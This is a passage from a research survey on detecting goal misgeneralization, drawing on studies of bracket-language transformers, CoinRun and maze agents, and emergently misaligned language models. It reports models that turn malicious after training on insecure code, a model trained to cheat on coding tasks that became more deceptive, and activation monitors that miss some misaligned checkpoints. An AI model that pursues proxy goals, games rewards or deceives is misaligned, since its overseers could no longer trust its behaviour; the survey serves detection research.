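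The models behaved differently on the shifted strings. Sixty-six followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule would have failed on many training strings, so these models must have used something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the opening-bracket rule was left over from earlier in training (see "Following the goal as it forms during training"). An investigator who had considered only counting and nesting would have been wrong about all 18.

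Li and colleagues examined a model's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. Each head gives every token in the string a weight that sets how much the token contributes to the head's output. They looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. A bracket counts as a violation if, up to and including it, closing brackets outnumber opening ones. In `()))`, the third and fourth brackets are violations. A head tracks violations in a string if its weights for the violations are all higher, or all lower, than its weights for the other brackets. Weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4 for `()))` would qualify. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

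They identified these heads using only strings like those in training, then predicted that any model with at least one would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the shifted strings, so having one was strong evidence that a model followed the rule. Lacking one was only weak evidence against it, because 32% of all the models that rejected more than half of the shifted strings had no such head.

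Li and colleagues also tested predictors on models not used to fit them. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

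A model's setup gave better predictions than its internals when other models with the same depth and weight decay were available for comparison; otherwise, the internals were more useful. The five statistics included the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They did not depend on any idea about nesting, yet they did slightly better than the heads the researchers had designed with nesting in mind. However, a predictor based on these statistics must be trained on models whose behaviour on shifted strings is already known.

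A second experiment trained 79 larger transformers, of about 19 million parameters each, to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fit both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front". Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces the correct question. Li and colleagues looked for an attention head that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention in at least 80% of training-like sentences.

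Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of them mostly followed the main-clause rule. That is only somewhat higher than the share among all the models, which the reported figures imply was about 67%. Among the 20 without the head, the share was about 40%. On held-out models, the head scored 0.76 on the measure in the table. All 79 models had the same design, so differences in training settings could not explain this.

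These results show that activations recorded before the goals separate can carry information about which one a model has learned. They do not show that an investigator could have found the signs without knowing the two rules in advance. ("Hindsight and blind tests" discusses how to score such predictions fairly.)

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

A natural explanation is that the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every attention head weight all tokens equally and measured how the models' answers changed.

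Some heads always favoured violations. In models whose heads did this on the shifted strings, flattening attention made the models follow the nesting rule less, as expected. Other heads, called "sign-matching" heads, favoured violations only if the last bracket was a violation, and otherwise favoured the remaining brackets. In models with these heads, flattening attention made the models follow the nesting rule more. The heads were therefore associated with rule-following across the population of models, but reduced it within each model. Flattening one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

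This finding depends on classifying the heads by what they do on shifted strings. A quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on training-like strings favoured violations on shifted ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on training-like strings, the only behaviour an investigator could observe before the shift, flattening either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the question-forming models, flattening the predictive heads changed almost nothing. So a predictive head may support the rule, oppose it or have no measurable effect on it.

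Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach with genetics studies that have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers without showing that hair colour causes the difference.

The ablations raise a more serious problem for testing features on ordinary levels. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on shifted strings. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues think that models may have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. If CoinRun agents are similar, we could delete a coin feature, see no change on ordinary levels, and still know little about what the feature does once the coin moves.

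### Why causal features predicted better elsewhere

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tried to predict whether each of the language model's answers would be correct after the prompts changed. Features that caused the model's answers predicted this better than features that only correlated with success.

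One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Earlier work had found that models solve it by comparing the price with each limit, and had located the activations that carry the results. Huang and colleagues' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Take the activations that carry one of these intermediate results from a new prompt.
2. Insert them into other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
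3. Check whether the model's answers change as the two-comparison mechanism predicts.

If they do, the model probably processed the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is likely to be right. The table compares this method with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt. As before, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The shifted prompts used a different currency format.

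| Method | Ordinary prompts | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe performed better on ordinary prompts, so an investigator who chose a method on that basis would have chosen the wrong one. Across five tasks, each with two kinds of change, counterfactual simulation ranked first in eight of the ten cases. It worked best where researchers already knew how the model solved the task. With ordinary prompts, it did no better than the model's own confidence on a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, probably because those questions share little except their format.

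The two studies can both be right because they make different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each would follow. A side effect of learning a rule can be a good marker for this, as long as models that learn the rule usually develop the side effect too. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model, where the question is whether a mechanism in the model has worked on a particular input. A feature that doesn't contribute to the answer can easily stop tracking this when the wording changes. They also found that even representations that strongly affected the answers could predict correctness poorly. This happened in early layers, perhaps because the model computed those representations properly whether or not it went on to make a mistake.

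For a CoinRun agent, a marker of the first kind would show whether the agent is one of those that run past coins, and finding such a marker requires a population of agents with different goals. Huang's approach could work with a single agent, but it requires a verified account of how that agent chooses its moves, which nobody has for CoinRun. It also starts from cases where the model succeeds and assumes that one mechanism explains the success. When two goals lead to the same behavior, at least two mechanisms explain the success equally well, so the investigator would first have to find out which one the agent uses.

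### Training against the unwanted goal

A developer who suspects a proxy might try to prevent the network from learning it, without collecting levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer finds a direction in a language model's activations that represents the unwanted concept and deletes it during further training, so that the training can't improve the model's answers by relying on it.

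*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of this method. Someone has to know and label the unwanted concept beforehand, and deleting the concept can make the model less capable if the model also uses it for legitimate purposes. Deleting "move right" would be an extreme case of the second weakness, since a CoinRun agent that couldn't represent moving right would probably never reach the coin.

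Their alternative, GRASP, tries to find the unwanted concept without a label. They use it on language models that, after learning to write insecure code, give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Every training example contained both insecure code and the manner of a programmer hiding bad intentions, so the training data did not separate the two. GRASP works as follows:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way and record how the weights in each layer changed.
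2. Find the strongest single component of each change, written uvᵀ, where v is a pattern in the layer's input and u is the pattern it produces in the output.
3. Discard the trained weights and train again from the original model, removing that component from every update.

If g is the update that training would normally make to a layer, the new update is

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

where the angle brackets measure how much of g lies along uvᵀ. Whatever the original model already represented there stays intact, but the new training can't directly add to it.

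The method assumes that the unwanted concept pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the component they find and the true one, where 1 is perfect, is then at least

1 − 2m/(s√n)

apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here s is the average strength of the unwanted push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and n is the number of directions over which the task's push spreads. With s = 10, m = 2 and n = 16, the match is at least 0.9. If s is no larger than m, the guarantee falls to 0.5 and may be of little use.

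In the insecure-code experiment, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model, which still performed 98% as well on the coding task as a model trained in the ordinary way. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold. It needs no shifted examples, though the researchers used unrelated questions to check that it had worked.

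GRASP seems unlikely to carry over to CoinRun, because it relies on a model that already treats the task and the unwanted concept as separate, so that suddenly pairing them produces large updates. A CoinRun network starts from random weights, without that separation. The largest component of its training might well be the skill of running right, which the agent needs whichever goal it pursues.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) takes a less ambitious approach to the same kind of misalignment, penalizing chosen sparse autoencoder features during training. Choosing those features requires a model that has already become misaligned and 44 test prompts that reveal the misalignment. The equivalent in CoinRun would be needing an agent already seen running past a moved coin.

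*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes several ways to stop training from reinforcing a concept. The developer can add the concept's direction to the activations during training, subtract the concept's contribution from the reward, or remove training examples that the concept explains well. The last two are a problem when the proxy explains the training rewards exactly as well as the goal does. In CoinRun, moving right explains the reward in every successful level, so subtracting its contribution or removing those levels would leave almost nothing to learn from. Changing the activations could still work, but only if the network has separate directions for the coin and for moving right.

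### Unlabelled levels and ACE

Another approach uses unlabelled data from the new setting to help distinguish the goal from its proxy. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) studies image classifiers under complete correlation, in which the intended feature and an unwanted one always occur together in the labelled data. Even a classifier with no training errors may then rely on the unwanted feature. The method, DivDis, also uses unlabelled images in which one feature sometimes appears without the other. It trains one network with several outputs that all fit the labelled data, and penalizes the outputs for making related predictions on the unlabelled images. This encourages them to rely on different features, and a little extra information is then enough to choose the right output.

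ACE, the algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues applied to CoinRun, extends this idea to reinforcement learning. The agent first learned in ordinary levels which situations bring reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins for 50 time steps each, heading mostly right and receiving no reward. ACE used images from this exploration and from training to produce the two candidate rewards described earlier. After a person picked the one for the coin, the agent trained on it for another 100,000 time steps in shifted levels.

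The retrained agent collected more coins, and it turned back for one in the scene where the standard agent had jumped endlessly against the end wall. In another level it went straight to a coin guarded by monsters, while the standard agent stayed stuck on the left. The retrained agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many of those misses were failures of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it produces its candidates.

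ACE can't work until the new setting is available, and it doesn't identify which goal the original agent had learned. It gets the two candidates by comparing images, and finding that both rewards fit the training data shows only that the data can't distinguish them. Knowing this would still help a developer decide which levels to build.

### What a CoinRun test would take

Repeating Li and colleagues' experiment on CoinRun would require many agents that trained only on ordinary levels and learned different goals. Ordinary training seems to produce almost only agents that run right, and researchers can't test a marker if every agent has the same goal. Moving the coin in some training levels would produce coin-seekers, but training would then separate the coin from the right end of the level, and the experiment is meant to study agents whose training doesn't. Varying the network's design, its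 size or the training method might produce a mixture, though nobody appears to have tried this systematically.

Training time is another obstacle. Each of the original CoinRun agents took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, so training 270 agents would take about 8,100 hours. Li and colleagues trained all their bracket models in about 25 hours.

The simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek would be a better place to start. An agent takes about 40 minutes to train, so 270 agents would take about 180 hours, and identical training already produces agents with different preferences. For an agent that learned to reach a yellow line, the red and green grids correspond to the coin and the wall in Hilton's example. Using only mazes with yellow lines, an investigator could apply integrated gradients to divide the actor's scores between the two grids, then use that division to predict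 whether each agent will choose a red line or a green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the role of the grids from behaviour and did not look inside the networks.

A good result would have to beat simpler predictors, which the bracket heads failed to do when the training settings were familiar. It should also hold for agent designs that the investigator had not used to develop the marker. Even then, it would apply most clearly to agents similar to ones whose behaviour in shifted levels is already known. A developer with a single large model, and no sister models with different goals, would have no population to learn the marker from.

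## Following the goal as it forms during training

A developer with a single model can still save checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different points in training. An agent may pursue a proxy early in training and the intended goal later, or keep its early goal as training continues. Researchers have studied both possibilities in small maze agents. They have also tested whether internal features in language models change before bad behaviour appears.

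### Three stages in an empty maze

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a mouse to find cheese in an 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls, a simplified version of the corner maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. In the main run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. (One caption gives about a third, but the stated setting implies 40%.) The mouse earned more reward the sooner it reached the cheese.

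Most training levels therefore distinguished the cheese from the corner. Even so, the agent typically went through three stages:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It took a shortest path to the corner, choosing one that passed through the cheese if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The agent spent a long time in each of the first two stages but moved quickly from the first to the second. If a developer had stopped training in the second stage, the agent would have gone to the corner and missed any cheese below it or to its right.

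When Elliott and colleagues raised the discount factor γ from 0.98 to 0.99, which makes distant rewards count for more, the agents went directly from the first stage to the third.

### Why a simple proxy can win early

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Regret here is the shortfall from the best possible return, averaged over the training levels. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which reflects how precisely the weights must be set for the policy to keep working. If many nearby settings do almost as well, the coefficient is low and the policy counts as simple.

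To estimate the coefficient, they start from a checkpoint and change its weights in thousands of small, partly random steps, with a pull back towards the starting point. They then compute

λ = 1,000 × (average regret of the nearby networks − regret of the checkpoint)

A coefficient of 30 therefore means that the nearby networks earn, on average, 0.03 less reward than the checkpoint, where the maximum per episode is 1.

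Their theory concerns an idealized learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and favours those with low regret over the n episodes it has seen. They prove that the learner's preference for a policy depends approximately on its free energy:

F = nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's regret and λ is its coefficient. The learner favours the policy with the lowest F. As n grows, the regret term grows much faster than the complexity term.

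Suppose that going to the corner has a regret of 0.1 and a coefficient of 10, while going to the cheese has no regret and a coefficient of 30. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Episodes seen | F for going to the corner | F for going to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 169 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 276 |

The learner switches from the corner policy to the cheese policy after about 1,460 episodes. If fewer levels distinguished the two goals and the corner policy's regret were only 0.002, the learner would switch after about 117,000 episodes. If no training level distinguished the goals, both policies would have zero regret and the learner would keep the simpler corner policy however long it trained.

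This would explain why CoinRun agents keep running right after millions of steps, and why randomizing the coin in just 2% of levels helps so much. The explanation assumes that "move right" has a lower coefficient than "reach the coin", which nobody appears to have measured. The theory also does not describe real training exactly. Elliott and colleagues say the link between their idealized learner and gradient-based training is still an open problem, and their proof assumes that an agent can't beat the best expected return by luck.

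### What the coefficient can and cannot detect

The measurements fit the prediction. Across 25 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the coefficient averaged 28.4 in the first stage, 126.2 in the second and 328.7 in the third. At each change of stage, the coefficient stepped up quickly while regret stepped down. The overall size of the weights rose steadily, without steps.

The coefficient also contains information that regret does not. It gradually declined during the third stage, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was producing simpler representations of the same policy.

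They also estimated the coefficient using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Agents in the second and third stages both play these levels perfectly, so they can't be distinguished by behaviour or regret. Yet the estimate often spiked, or its slope changed abruptly, when the agent switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. This is direct evidence that a change of goal can be detected using only levels where both goals lead to the same behaviour.

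However, the signal was noisy and varied much more within and between runs than when the estimate used all the training levels. The researchers also knew from the other levels when each switch had happened. Without that knowledge, an investigator who saw a spike could not tell whether the agent had switched from the corner to the cheese, switched the other way, or reorganized its network without changing its goal.

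The coefficient is a single number, so it can't identify the agent's goal. In a symmetrical maze, policies of going to the top left corner and to the bottom right should have about the same coefficient. Elliott and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, estimating it separately for each layer, as other researchers have done to follow attention heads as they specialize. The method also detects only changes. A standard CoinRun agent may run right from early in training until the end, in which case its checkpoints would show no switch between goals.

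### Early goals persist

An agent can also keep part of an old goal after it learns a new one. Li and colleagues suspected something similar in the bracket models that fell back on an opening-bracket rule. Brown and Young tested for this directly by training maze agents on one object and then on another.

Each stage lasted 3 million steps, and the agent earned reward only for reaching that stage's object. In some training sequences, the maze also held a distractor object that gave no reward. Brown and Young then put each of their 298 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs that can be made from four colours and six shapes. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first.

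They first checked whether the agents' choices were coherent. If they are, one score per object should be enough to predict every choice:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

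The effects of earlier training were clear in the 108 agents that trained without distractors. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to others. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in agents that had never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. Since red already led it to the reward, it had less to gain from learning about the shape. Psychologists call this effect "blocking" when it occurs in animals. Blocking may also be why CoinRun agents ignore coins, since running right already earns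 the reward.

### Forecasting the goal from the training recipe

Brown and Young also built a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from its training recipe, meaning the sequence of goals and distractors. It never looks at the agent's network. Instead, it simulates training with just ten adjustable numbers, where the real network has 4.8 million:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others.
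2. Give the object a value v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten adjustable numbers, and S is a fixed table that sets how strongly each feature affects learning and how much the features are confused with one another.
3. For each stage of training, adjust w in 100 small steps to increase J = p + τh(p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^−v) is the probability of going for the goal. The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from reaching 1. When there is a distractor, p also takes its value into account.
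4. Start the next stage from the w that the last stage produced.
5. Use the final values to predict how often the agent will choose each object in a pair, or neither.

The table S, the constant τ and the starting value of w contain 57 numbers in total. Brown and Young fitted them once, to the choices of many real agents, and used the same numbers for every recipe.

A simplified case shows how the method reproduces their findings. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, w starts at zero, and each stage continues until the goal's value reaches 1.4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.7 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.7 because it is red, so training on it in the second stage adds only 0.35 each to red and cross.

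| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The agent still values diamonds and now values red more, but the first stage of training limits how much value crosses gain. The red diamond is now worth 1.75 and the red cross 1.4, so this agent would prefer its old goal to the one it had just learned. The effects in the fitted table are less even, with crosses having by far the strongest effect on learning and black, the colour of the walls, again near the bottom.

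The method correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.71% of pairs on the agents used to fit it, again excluding near-ties. It was right in 79.03% by a stricter measure that considers only the choice between the two objects. For recipes the method had not seen, Brown and Young report the average error in the predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, where 0 is perfect. They compare the method with versions that ignore the order of training or consider only the last stage.

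| Predictor | Error on unseen recipes | Error on two-stage recipes after fitting only to one-stage recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Considering only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's history clearly matters, since predictions based only on the last training stage are much worse. The order of the stages adds little on average, but it can matter a lot when two goals share a feature.

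If a developer can predict an agent's goal from how it was trained, inspecting the network is worthwhile only if it improves on that prediction. In CoinRun, it is hard to improve on even the crude prediction that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end will run right.

Inspecting agents is most likely to beat forecasting from the training recipe when the same recipe produces different goals, as it did for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's yellow-line agents. The forecast would be the same for all of them, but inspecting their networks might reveal the differences. Brown and Young trained one agent per recipe, so their data can't show how much of the remaining error comes from seeds.

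The forecast also relies on tests in changed environments, because Brown and Young fitted it to agents whose choices between new objects they had already measured. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes in a maze. Applying the method to CoinRun would require a different description of goals, because "move right" is not a feature of any object.

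### Early warning in language models

Language models trained on insecure code or bad advice can give malicious answers, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Unlike in the CoinRun failure, the training answers are themselves bad, but researchers can still use emergent misalignment to test whether a model's internals change before its behaviour does.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report that an internal feature was a warning sign where behavioural tests showed none. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most important one was active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misaligned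 answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

They then trained copies of the model on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad ones. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

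This compares separately trained models, so it does not show that the feature rises first within a single training run. The models trained on 5% bad data may also have been harmless, in which case the feature was a sign of what more bad data would do, not of a goal those models already had. Wang and colleagues had also found the feature by studying models they knew were misaligned. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the misalignment test, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100 of 2.1 million, but someone would have had to recognize its importance.

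A model trained to cheat on coding tasks is a better example of a feature revealing a hidden fault. It also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied when misalignment emerges during finetuning. Every ten training steps, they measured how far a model's activations had moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A monitor used these measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. Across 468 checkpoints from four models, it missed 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others.

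The monitor rarely gave advance warning, though. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run full behavioural tests. The monitor also depends on earlier runs in which the misbehaviour was known. On a larger model that it had not been calibrated for, it missed every misaligned checkpoint, and after recalibration it still missed 16.4%.

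Other internal signals have been less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that changes in the direction of weight updates and the size of gradients did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

Testing behaviour frequently during training is a strong alternative to examining the network. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes testing checkpoints every five steps while models learned to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared, so a developer could stop training at that point. This works only if the tests bring out the bad behaviour, and ordinary CoinRun levels do not.

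## Telling pursuit of a proxy from a failure of skill

A low score on a changed level doesn't show why the agent failed. A CoinRun agent that misses a moved coin may have been pursuing the proxy of running to the right, or it may have tried to reach the coin and lacked the skill. An agent that pursues a proxy needs training levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal, while an agent that lacks skill needs practice with the kind of task it failed.

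### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to judge from behaviour alone whether a system is pursuing a goal. The method compares two explanations of the system's trajectory (the sequence of its observations and moves). One is that the system is an agent, which picks moves that serve a goal. The other is that it is a device, which reacts to its current observation according to a rule.

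Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. For a trajectory τ, they calculate

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with goal R would produce the trajectory, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d would. The weights η are prior probabilities, which the tester chooses. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the trajectory came from an agent is

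P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

They count low-reward behaviour as goal misgeneralization if p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ).

The test used a 20 by 20 grid, where any square the agent could reach was a possible goal. The calculation allows for mistakes by assuming that an agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise, and it averages over every ε from 0 to 1. A device chooses its move based on the type of cell ahead of it. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

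| Trajectory | Agent, −log p_agt | Device, −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the gap is 15.9, so the trajectory is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as likely to come from an agent as from a device. For the capability failure, the gap is 3 in favor of a device, so the trajectory is about 20 times as likely to come from a device as from an agent, and the probability of an agent is 0.047. The published 0.067 was presumably calculated from unrounded figures.

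These were easy cases, because Langosco and colleagues generated the trajectories with simple rules instead of training agents. The misgeneralizing trajectory took a shortest path to the old goal. The capability-failure trajectory moved at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the route it was assumed to have memorized.

Orseau and colleagues tried a harder case, in which a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. The agent explanation still fit better than the alternative (72.04 against 83.53, where lower is better), so a system can look like an agent even when it is unskilled. This is a problem for the definition, because a clumsy CoinRun agent that seeks the coin but keeps dying behaves like an agent and earns little reward, so it would count as misgeneralizing even though it has the right goal.

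To separate it from an agent that runs right, the tester also has to infer which goal the agent has:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Updating on the agent's trajectory raises the probability of goals that explain it well and lowers the probability of the rest. If two goals explain it equally well, as "move right" and "reach the wall" do until the agent reaches the wall, their relative probabilities stay as the tester set them.

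The result also depends on which devices the tester considers. When Orseau and colleagues made a system follow walls, the device explanation scored better than the agent explanation (20.09 to 45.55, where lower is better), because "turn right at a wall" accounts for nearly every move. By that standard, the wall-following agent that Marton and colleagues trained on DistShift may not have been pursuing a goal. CoinRun is less clear because, although "run right and jump at obstacles" is a simple rule, timing a jump over a moving saw is more complicated.

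*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from problems like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on how the tester formalizes goals and agents, and probes depend on what the tester takes internal states to mean. Orseau and colleagues partly agree, since they call their own probability subjective. The objection matters less when an investigator only wants to compare two named goals that predict different moves.

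The calculation requires the best moves for every candidate goal. This is feasible on a small grid, but Langosco and colleagues say that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, where it is also hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler check in their mazes. They measured the agents' ordinary return in non-distinguishing levels, then scored the same agents on the proxy in distinguishing levels, for example giving 1 point for reaching the corner. The agents did well in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing levels, their proxy scores were high where their true returns were low, whereas poor skill would have lowered the proxy scores too. This check requires the tester to name the proxy first, which was hard even in the keys and chests game. There they counted the keys an agent carried, since no distinguishing level had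 more than three chests within reach.

### Possible signs inside the network

If an agent's skills survive the change and only its goal is wrong, there should be several signs of this in its network. Researchers have measured some of these signs in misgeneralizing agents, and others are still conjecture.

| Possible sign of a proxy | Status |
|---|---|
| Hazard features still work in shifted levels | Conjecture; Hilton and colleagues tested the saw feature only in ordinary levels |
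| The value estimate rises towards the wrong place | Measured in CoinRun agents |
| The network locates the intended goal, but the agent goes elsewhere | Partly measured, in a maze agent |
| The network contains a plan that leads to the proxy | Conjecture |
| Action probabilities stay confident | Measured in a maze agent, in a few hand-made mazes |

None of these signs is decisive. A working saw feature shows that one skill is intact, but the agent may still have been unable to reach this particular coin. The critic's estimate peaked at the end wall, yet the actor ran through it, so the estimate is a poor predictor of the actor's behavior.

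Confidence is ambiguous too. Trim and Grayston's maze agent strongly favoured moving towards the corner, which does not look like the behaviour of a lost agent. But an agent can also be confident about a bad jump. ("Detecting in the agent's representations that goal and proxy have come apart" covers action uncertainty as an alarm.)

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* provides the best evidence that an agent can detect the intended goal and still go elsewhere. Its agent trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 region. In about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the corner.

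In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The agent could therefore find the cheese and steer by it, so a general inability to detect cheese is unlikely to be why it went to the corner. It may still have detected distant cheese poorly. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected its choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese had to look close to attract it. The study also found channels for the intended goal but none for the corner.

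Language models provide evidence that plans can be read. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write programs in two to four steps. They used the outputs of 122 attention heads to describe the next step before the model began writing it. The descriptions were correct about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line and at least 90% of the time at the indentation, three tokens before the step began. When they inserted the same outputs while the model worked on a program in another language, it carried out that step in up to 96% of cases.

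The model was doing what the prompt asked, so this shows that a plan can be readable but leaves open whether a wrong one would be. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on a model that training on risky financial advice had made misaligned. When the model was asked about a troublesome husband, its readout suggested that it would recommend drastic action, while the original model's readout was milder. They present this only as an example and give no success rate.

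### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent that is wrong about its surroundings can make a bad move that is reasonable given what it believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such moves. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in grids written out as text. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes, and the model attempted each one ten times.

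They then compared the model's moves with its internal map:

1. Record the model's activations just before it starts to reason about a move.
2. Use a probe to predict what the model represents in each cell: itself, the goal, a wall or open floor.
3. Calculate the best moves on this decoded map.
4. Check whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It located walls imprecisely but usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate, with 88.4% in nearly open grids and 37.4% in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

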